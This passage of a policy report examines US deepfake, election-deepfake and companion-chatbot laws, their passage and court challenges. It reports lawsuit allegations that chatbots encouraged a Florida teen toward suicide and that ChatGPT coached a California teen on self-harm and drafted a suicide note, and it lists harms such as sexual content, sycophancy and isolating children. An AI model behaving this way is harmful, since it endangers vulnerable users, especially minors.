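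The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, while the scandal continued. The scandal may have helped, but the Senate had passed the same idea in 2024 without any scandal about Grok, and the House has not acted on it since. The evidence that the scandal influenced legislation is stronger in Minnesota. Its bill failed in 2025, when negotiators from the two chambers left it out of a larger public-safety package, as FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* recounts. In spring 2026 it passed the state Senate by 65 to 0 and the House by 132 to 1. In court the state has said it acted against the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, generate. But Kelley and her legislators had written the bill about a year before the scandal, so the scandal at most sped up its passage.

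### What Minnesota's law requires

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify images, nudifying images for them, or advertising a service that nudifies images. Nudifying means altering or generating an image of an identifiable person to show an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would think it belonged to that person. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which presumably protects ordinary photo editors.

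Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money goes to services for crime victims. An earlier draft made $500,000 the minimum, according to a Minnesota House Research Department summary. Making it the maximum greatly reduced the risk to companies, because a court can now impose a low penalty for a minor violation.

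The law's definition of "intimate part" comes from an existing statute, and the right to sue is familiar, but the central duty is new. A company must ensure that its product cannot do a specific thing, no matter who is using it. This duty applies before any image exists and binds the developer along with everyone else who controls a service, which makes this harm-specific law resemble a frontier safety law. It passed with one dissenting vote, so a new kind of duty is not enough by itself to defeat a bill. The lone opponent, Republican Drew Roach, argued that it did not address the root cause.

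Serious resistance came after the law passed. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. A federal trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

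xAI says that Grok Imagine has rigorous protections against sexualizing real people, and it has begun suing users who it alleges get around them. In effect the company wants the law to stay where most states have left it, on the person who makes the image. The federal government has partly taken its side. In August the Justice Department told the trial court that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law, though it took no position on whether to block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

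Some critics of the Minnesota statute have no sympathy for xAI. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, calls nudification apps bad and thinks people should shun those who use them, but considers the statute far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. There is some support for this view in the statute's definition, which does not mention consent, so on its face a service could break the law by altering an adult's picture at that adult's request.

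A Wyoming bill drew opposition at an earlier stage. NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, told legislators in February 2026 that it supported criminalizing the distribution of sexual deepfakes. But it opposed the bill, partly because developers would lose their immunity if they "should have known" that people would mainly use their system for illegal purposes. NetChoice asked legislators to require actual knowledge instead, and it also objected to an unrelated section on political speech (NetChoice, 2026).

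Opposition grew as duties shifted toward developers. Meta and Snap endorsed a removal duty, OpenAI endorses lawsuits against users, and NetChoice accepts criminal penalties for distributors. Companies began to resist when a law could make them liable for what their own systems produced. This fits the explanation based on cost to industry, although in Minnesota the votes barely reflected this resistance.

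### Whether the laws reduce the abuse

The best available study finds no reduction in harm in the months after Congress acted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked at the House's passage of TAKE IT DOWN on April 28, 2025, and the shutdown on May 5 of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. From November 2024 to the end of September 2025, they tracked activity on the anonymous forum 4chan and two large sites that they call A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

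To estimate what would have happened without the House vote, the researchers built a comparison for each deepfake section from other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted to closely match the deepfake section before the vote. The estimated effect is any gap that opened between the two afterward. The researchers then ran the same calculation on the comparison sections, where they expected no effect, to see how often a gap that striking appeared by chance. The table reports this frequency as the p-value.

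| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Site A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Site B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Site B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Site B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
| Site B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

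Five of the seven measures rose, and the other two showed no significant change. The 4chan result had a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with only ten sections to rank. The gap there is large, and the board averaged about 10,000 posts a week over the whole period. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, coworkers or classmates.

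Some of the increase must come from people who moved from MrDeepfakes, but they may not account for all of it. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts in total, or roughly 130 a week over seven years. The gap on site A alone was more than five times that. But posts on the two sites may not be equivalent.

The study is much better evidence against a large fall than for a rise caused by the law. Activity on site A began climbing in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around the time of a compliance deadline under a British online safety law. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. AI image generators were also improving throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts more than posts in the comparison sections even without the law.

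The data also end almost eight months before platforms had to start removing images and a year before the first offender was sentenced, so they measure the effect of a new crime that prosecutors had barely begun to charge. The 48-hour rule may work better on mainstream services, which have a US address and a reputation to protect. On the three sites in the study, the researchers saw no evidence that images were being removed.

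They point to a precedent from 2018, when Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking and two large sex-advertising sites closed. Within months, advertisements and visits rose on sites outside American jurisdiction. MrDeepfakes similarly opened that year, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

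## Election deepfake laws and the courts

If sympathy for particular victims decided which AI bills pass, election deepfake laws should have trailed far behind sexual deepfake laws. A sexual deepfake harms a private person, often a teenager, whom legislators can meet. An election deepfake usually harms a candidate, who can respond with the help of a staff and a public platform. It also harms voters, who may never learn they were misled.

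Election deepfake laws have spread somewhat less widely than laws on sexual deepfakes. Texas and California passed the first election deepfake laws in 2019, the same year Virginia extended its revenge-porn statute to cover deepfakes. By July 2025, 28 states had laws on election deepfakes and 45 had laws on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia. In Hayden's count, laws on political advertising are about as numerous as laws on sexual deepfakes of adults.

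The legislators voting on these bills were possible targets of deepfakes themselves. *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details* (Goldberg, 2025) examined ten of the state laws and found that legislators worried about election security, about fake speech damaging their own reputations and chances of re-election, and about voters' access to accurate information. The last concern got the most attention, but politicians have an obvious reason to talk about the public's right to know rather than their own re-election.

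The text of California's 2024 ban, A.B. 2839, suggests that legislators were protecting themselves. It covered fakes of elected officials as well as candidates, and only fakes likely to hurt them. Flattering fakes remained legal, though they deceive voters just as much. So legislators may have seen identifiable victims of election deepfakes after all, namely themselves, though their motive would then be self-interest rather than sympathy.

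### Labels and bans

Most states allow election deepfakes that carry a label. Of the first 20 states to pass laws on them, 17 required a label and three (California, Minnesota and Texas) banned them, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes both label requirements and bans.

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 is a label law that applies from February of each even-numbered year until the general election. It prohibits recklessly distributing an unlabeled political advertisement that uses AI or other digital tools to show someone doing or saying something they did not, if a reasonable viewer would believe it. A sender violates the law only if they also disregarded a risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote.

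The same advertisement is legal if it carries a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text, and anyone who altered existing footage must cite the original. A first offense is a petty misdemeanor, and the person depicted can sue. The Act put almost no burden on the technology industry, because it exempts AI developers and also exempts platforms unless they know the content is deceptive and intend to deceive.

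AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* explains that Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute a deceptive deepfake within 90 days before an election to influence voters. Labeling the deepfake is no defense. Ballotpedia found time limits of some kind in 18 of the 28 states. Kentucky's bill set a 45-day limit. California's ban ran from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and Goldberg calculated that a general election followed by a primary and a special election would keep it in force for nearly a year.

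### The votes and the robocall

R Street added up the votes in five states whose bills had advanced by early 2025 (Kentucky, Maryland, Montana, South Dakota and Virginia) and found that 83% were in favor. Support exceeded 90% in the Kentucky House and the South Dakota Senate, while the Virginia Senate approved its bill by only 22 to 18. All but one of the opponents were Republicans. These margins are comfortable but well short of the near-unanimous support for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Some supporters also worried about free speech, and Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills over that concern, according to Goldberg.

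The best-known incident behind the bills was a January 2024 call to thousands of New Hampshire voters, in which a fake voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. California's legislators introduced A.B. 2839 the following month and cited the call in their findings. When Governor Newsom signed the bill, he pointed instead to a parody advertisement by Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator, in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called her the "ultimate diversity hire". The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) points out that the bill predated the video by months.

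Some of the laws, including Minnesota's, passed before the robocall, so they were not a response to it. The court record in Hawaii does not show whether legislators there considered any real example. Many of these laws were based on predicted harm, much as frontier safety bills are.

### What the judges decided

The First Amendment protects most false statements, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation, and it protects political speech most strongly. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Judges have agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but they have found that the election deepfake laws restrict more speech than necessary.

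| Law | Design | Ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California A.B. 2839 | Ban, with labels for parody | August 2025: too broad and too vague | Blocked |
| California A.B. 2655 | Removal duty on large platforms | August 2025: conflicts with federal law | Blocked; state has appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Label | January 2026: less restrictive options exist | Struck down |
| Montana S.B. 25 | Label | September 2026: probably too broad | Blocked for two plaintiffs only |
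| Minnesota's 2023 law | Ban | No ruling on free speech | In force |

Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed the California bills, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers. Judge John Mendez paused A.B. 2839 about two weeks later and struck it down the next summer. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California compared the ban with defamation law, which lets people sue over harm they have actually suffered. But A.B. 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects, and it let anyone who received that content sue, even over a repost.

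California also failed to show that fact-checking, public education or lawsuits under existing law would not work. Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one confined to false statements about when, where and how to vote. Allowing parody if it was labeled did not save the ban, because a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Kohls had already marked his video as parody, but his lawyers said California's required disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos.

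The companion law, A.B. 2655, required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, was among the challengers (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Mendez found that the law violated Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post (The Washington Times, 2025). He declined to rule on the free-speech arguments (Ballotpedia, *AI deepfake policy in California*). California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal requirement does not face the same Section 230 challenge, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

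In 2025, R Street described labels as the lighter option, one that no federal court had blocked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii blocked Hawaii's label requirement on January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to resume for the election year. The plaintiffs were the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The court's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the label as compelled speech, which must pass the same strict test as a ban. Experts for both sides thought better media literacy would help people recognize deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that improving it would take more resources than a ban, and the judge replied that a state cannot give up free speech to save effort. The state also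 conceded that much of what the law restricted would count as defamation anyway.

Montana's case involved flyers from a political committee, Accountability in State Government, that had altered photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Under S.B. 25, a first violation carries a fine of up to $500, but repeated violations can lead to two years in prison. The judge found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content because it applied to negative advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order allowed the committee and its treasurer, a former Republican legislator, to run AI-generated advertisements in the general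 election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). The law still binds everyone else, because the Supreme Court has limited judges' power to block a law for people who have not sued.

X Corp. also challenged Minnesota's ban. A judge ruled in December 2025 that the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw explains that the law can apply to people who spread deepfakes but not to the platform that carries them. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint for the same reason. In a separate case, an appeals court let enforcement continue because the challenger, state Representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake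 Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Minnesota's flat ban therefore remains in force while courts have rejected milder label laws, but only because no court has yet decided whether the ban is constitutional.

These losses are not fully independent, because California, Hawaii and Montana all fall under the same federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, and the Hawaii decision relied partly on the California one. Judges elsewhere may disagree, and courts have not ruled on most of the other states' laws. Still, a legislator drafting a label law in 2027 would have little reason to be confident that it would survive a court challenge.

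### Why Congress and the agencies did not follow

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley proposed banning deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates, and Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski proposed requiring labels on political advertisements made with AI. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024. In July, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass them by unanimous consent, but Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, objected.

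A single objection was enough to block the election bills from passing the Senate by unanimous consent, while 83% support is plenty to pass a bill in a state chamber. No senator objected to TAKE IT DOWN. The election bills would have regulated senators' own campaigns and their opponents', and those who objected had a serious constitutional argument. Because the harm and the proposed remedies were much the same in Washington as in the states, this result supports the explanation based on veto-holders.

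Two federal agencies considered rules on AI in political advertising, but neither adopted one. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) needs four votes to act, and neither party can hold more than three of its six seats. In August 2023 it invited comments on a petition to regulate deepfakes in campaign advertising. A year later it declined to write a rule, saying that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating another campaign applies regardless of the technology used. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring broadcasters to disclose AI in political advertisements. The FCC has no comparable power over online advertising, where many deepfakes spread. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had opposed the idea, became its chairman in January 2025, and the proposal went no further.

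The FCC's one binding decision came weeks after the Biden call, when it ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. The ruling needed no new statute and no agreement about political speech in general, so it fits the idea that extensions of existing law pass most easily.

### Whether the deepfakes mattered

R Street found little evidence that AI affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. R Street is not a neutral source, but the most prominent case is consistent with its finding. Biden won the New Hampshire primary by a wide margin as a write-in candidate, despite a robocall that imitated his voice. Existing law also applied to Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, though with mixed results. The FCC fined him $6 million under its caller identification rules, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

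The states' expert evidence in court was mostly about what deepfakes can do. California's expert cited research that deepfakes can confuse people and lead some not to vote. The plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii argued that written misinformation is also convincing and spreads quickly. Neither point establishes how many votes a deepfake has changed in a real election, which is very hard to measure.

Goldberg makes a reasonable case that the danger is greater in local races, where few reporters are left to correct a fake and candidates may not be able to afford a lawyer. Montana's 2026 legislative races fit that description. But someone with ordinary photo-editing software could have added the same flags and pronouns, and no one knows whether the flyers changed any votes.

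Labels might even do some harm. R Street warns that once voters expect a label on manipulated material, they may trust false material that lacks one. Goldberg notes that a label discloses only that someone altered the content, not whether its message is false.

Legislators passed election deepfake laws by large majorities before anyone had shown that the harm was large, and the laws later lost in court in three states. Easy passage is therefore poor evidence that an AI law was needed or that it will last. The timing also weakens the argument that deepfake laws passed because their harms were documented, since legislators who would not act on forecasts about frontier models did act on forecasts about elections.

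## Companion-chatbot and child-safety laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she alleges that the company drew him in with addictive features and inappropriate content, and that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died.

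Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him on self-harm and drafted a suicide note, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. No court had decided whether their allegations were true when California's legislators voted on two chatbot bills that September. Some officials have since repeated the allegations as fact.

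The parents took a large part in the legislative debate that followed. Garcia held a press conference with Padilla, the Democratic state senator who wrote one of the bills, and testified for it at several hearings. When Padilla learned of Adam Raine's death, he wrote to every member of the legislature about it. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that parents also appeared at a US Senate hearing in September 2025.

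It is hard to tell how many votes they changed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the other bill, A.B. 1064, said that outcry over such cases helped it pass. But the Assembly had already approved it by 59 votes to 12 in June, before the Raines sued, according to the vote history in FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). In September the Assembly approved the final version by 60 to 8, and three Republicans switched from no to yes. The Senate had narrowed the bill in between, which could explain the switches just as well.

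### Two bills, one governor

On October 13, 2025, Governor Newsom signed Padilla's S.B. 243, which covers what a chatbot company must tell its users and how it must respond when they talk about suicide. The same day, he vetoed A.B. 1064, which would have limited which companion chatbots companies could offer to children. The provisions in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and its analysis of the vetoed bill, *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

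| | S.B. 243 (signed) | A.B. 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Keep under-18s off any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harmful behaviors |
| Added duties for minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break; reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual urging | None, because the whole bill concerned minors |
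| Knowledge of age | Applies to users the company knows are minors | From 2027, the company must reasonably determine that a user is not a child |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| Final votes | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | Assembly 60–8, Senate 31–6 |

A.B. 1064 listed six kinds of behavior that a chatbot must not be foreseeably capable of. The first was encouraging a child toward self-harm, violence, drugs or disordered eating. The second was offering therapy without a professional's supervision or discouraging a child from seeking help. The others were encouraging a child to harm others or break the law, engaging in sexual interactions, excessive sycophancy (validating a user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy or safety), and putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards.

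A company can comply with S.B. 243 by maintaining its protocol, showing the notices and filing reports. A.B. 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage an eating disorder, even if the chatbot had never done so. Garcia said after the signing that a chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide, but S.B. 243 only requires a protocol for preventing such content and does not guarantee that the protocol will work.

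An earlier, stronger version of S.B. 243 required companies to undergo regular audits by an independent third party and to report how often their chatbots brought up suicide, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243*. The enacted law requires them to report only how often they referred users to crisis services. Amendments on September 4 replaced the audits with self-reporting, exempted many smart speakers and video-game characters, and limited the three-hour reminders to known minors, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the changes.

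Several of the bill's early supporters then withdrew their support, including the Tech Oversight Project, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored A.B. 1064. The pediatricians feared that parents would think their children were protected when they were not. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the signed law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

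Industry groups lobbied against A.B. 1064. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, came to accept S.B. 243 as the alternative. TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a coalition of startups opposed both bills.

In its veto request, CCIA (2025) estimated that A.B. 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, would reduce state tax revenue by $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in the worst case. This estimate assumed that California would lose most of the economic growth expected from AI because of the bill. In CCIA's more modest scenario, 2,000 jobs would leave the state, and the lost revenue would be about $44 million a year.

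Newsom wrote in his veto message that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI, and that teenagers need to learn to use it safely. Lima-Strong's *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (2025) notes that the industry had made similar criticisms in letters, articles and advertisements. The veto message did not mention taxes. Newsom also promised to work on a new bill the following year.

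S.B. 243 and A.B. 1064 involved the same legislature, year, governor and bereaved families, so the most likely reason for their different fates is the strength of the duty each imposed. The stronger duty in A.B. 1064 made little difference to legislators. The bill drew only seven more no votes than S.B. 243 in the Assembly and three more in the Senate. It passed each chamber by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators held no override vote and struck it from their files in January 2026. The stronger duty did matter to the governor. His staff had also helped shape S.B. 243, so he could sign that bill for the families while vetoing A.B. 1064.

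The same limited evidence of harm supported both bills. Newsom's message said society had a responsibility to address "a handful of disturbing instances." Supporters of A.B. 1064 also cited Common Sense Media's finding that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions. Nobody had estimated how many children chatbots injure. A year earlier, Newsom had faulted S.B. 1047 for lacking an empirical analysis of AI systems, so he seems to have asked for less evidence when there were particular victims.

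### The ballot measure and Adam's Law

After the veto, Common Sense Media prepared a California ballot initiative that would have banned children from using some AI systems. OpenAI prepared a competing initiative that largely reflected existing law. The two merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed A.B. 1064 only months before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

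The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and submit to audits, and banned advertising targeted at children. It dropped private lawsuits and left enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child-safety groups considered the protections insufficient. These groups also objected that such rules should go through the legislature. The two sponsors halted the campaign.

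Legislators took over much of the measure's framework. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote S.B. 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists its main requirements:

- Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot.
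- Independent auditors must check compliance and send their findings to the attorney general.
- Companies must take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including sexual material, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and attempts to isolate a child from family and friends.
- Companies must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.
- Only a parent can change the default limits on time, notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations.

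Families can sue over some violations, which partly restores the private lawsuits that the ballot measure had dropped. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other US law requires a comprehensive risk assessment for child users or independent child-safety audits. Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16.

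Adam's Law requires much more of companies than S.B. 243 did, yet only four legislators voted against it. One reason is that it addresses the objection in Newsom's veto. A company no longer has to show that its chatbot cannot produce harmful outputs, only that it took reasonable measures to prevent the listed ones. In addition, OpenAI had changed sides. It said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", as CalMatters reported. By then the company was defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit and had already accepted audits in the ballot measure.

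In July, however, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive, and the startups' coalition said the costs would fall hardest on small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists both positions. Adam's Law was not cheap for companies, but the industry was divided over it, so the idea that bills pass only when they cost companies little needs some adjustment.

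### From disclosure to product design

New York had acted before California, in May 2025, when Governor Hochul signed a budget that included a law requiring companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to talk of suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws as of September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. Brennen's count of 14 states is higher because it includes similar laws.

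All twelve states require disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All but New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors, such as parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content or emotional manipulation. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

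Connecticut went furthest by prohibiting companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues point out that its list of harmful interactions is broader than those in the other states' laws. The test is close to the one Newsom had rejected in A.B. 1064. The same kind of duty failed under one Democratic governor and became law in another Democratic state within a year, which fits the explanation that a few people with the power to block a bill decide whether it becomes law.

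On October 28, 2026, Hochul signed a second New York law, which bans companion chatbots from using twelve "unsafe" features with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person, that it has emotions or opinions, or that it has an actual relationship with the child. The law also covers flattery, sexual material and encouraging secrecy, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and penalties could include shutting a chatbot down. At the signing, Hochul, who was running for re-election, shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

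In both states, a law on notices and crisis referrals was followed by one on how the product behaves, about 11 months later in California and 17 in New York. This suggests that a weak first law can make a stronger one easier to pass. California provides some direct evidence, since Adam's Law amends S.B. 243 and keeps its definition of a companion chatbot, so legislators did not have to argue again over what to regulate. Critics of S.B. 243 had feared that a weak law would instead set a harmful precedent.

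But in the meantime, more families also sued, OpenAI changed its position, and the threat of a ballot measure gave companies a reason to bargain. An earlier disclosure law probably helps, but it isn't necessary, since Connecticut regulated product design without passing one first.

Adam's Law now has much in common with a frontier safety law. It imposes duties on companies before anyone is hurt and requires outside audits, which California left out of S.B. 53. Legislators were willing to impose preventive duties on AI companies when the people at risk were children and some families had already lost a child.

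### Vagueness, age checks and speech

Critics of these laws say companies cannot tell what the laws forbid. Opponents of A.B. 1064 gave the example of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real. A kind answer might count as putting the user's beliefs ahead of the facts, but an accurate one would disappoint the child. They also argued that ordinary advice about healthy eating could encourage a user's undisclosed eating disorder. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) adds the complaint that regulators would have to decide what is factual.

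Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill covered only the most harmful behavior and required chatbots for children to be "safe by design". The drafters of Adam's Law nevertheless changed the sycophancy rule. The late June 2026 draft defined a chatbot as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences mainly to increase engagement, and as excessively sycophantic if that validation was likely to impair the user's judgment. This definition did not mention factual accuracy, so it largely avoided the Santa problem.

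New York's list is more open to the same criticism. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that praises a child's essay might be encouraging the child or flattering them.

A law that protects only users whom a company knows to be minors, as S.B. 243 does, gives the company little reason to find out users' ages. The Tech Oversight Project warned that companies could easily ignore such a rule. But checking everyone's age means collecting personal information from adults as well as children, and CCIA warned that A.B. 1064 would lead to intrusive verification. The 2026 laws try to limit this data collection. California relies on a signal that gives a user's age bracket, while New York requires companies to offer a method that does not use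 government identification and to delete the data afterward. Some teenagers will still get around either approach.

Free speech may become the most serious objection. CCIA noted that in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and argued that minors also have a right to receive information from chatbots. Several legislators acknowledged in July 2025 that their technology bills could face tough challenges in federal court, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

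Supporters of A.B. 1064 answered that the harm comes from design choices, such as making a chatbot simulate affection, rather than from the ideas it conveys. In May 2025, a federal judge in Garcia's case declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but other judges may disagree. Judges have struck down election deepfake laws for restricting speech based on its content. A ban on chatbots expressing opinions looks more vulnerable to that argument than a requirement to assess risks and hire an auditor.

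### Federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, a month after parents appeared before the Senate. The bill would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require age verification, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. It is stricter than A.B. 1064, which Newsom considered too close to a ban even though it would have let children use companion chatbots that met its safety test.

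Members of Congress have also proposed milder bills. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and the SAFE Bots Act would require disclosures and crisis referrals much like those in S.B. 243. None of these bills had become law by late October 2026, when New York passed its second chatbot law.

Child-safety bills do not pass easily everywhere. Like the state bills, the federal bills had sponsors from both parties and the support of grieving parents. State legislators could also act without waiting for Congress, because Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

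### Suing OpenAI under existing law

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company violated consumer-protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

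The attorneys general did not need a new law, and if they win or settle, they could obtain some of the product changes that legislators have been seeking. CalMatters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion to settle a case in which states accused it of damaging teenagers' mental health. Meta also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop sending minors notifications during school hours.

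Lawsuits are slow, and they work best when a court can examine the cases of injured people. The states will have to prove what ChatGPT did and that OpenAI misled the public about it. More than a dozen private suits against the company involve similar questions.

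## Frontier safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

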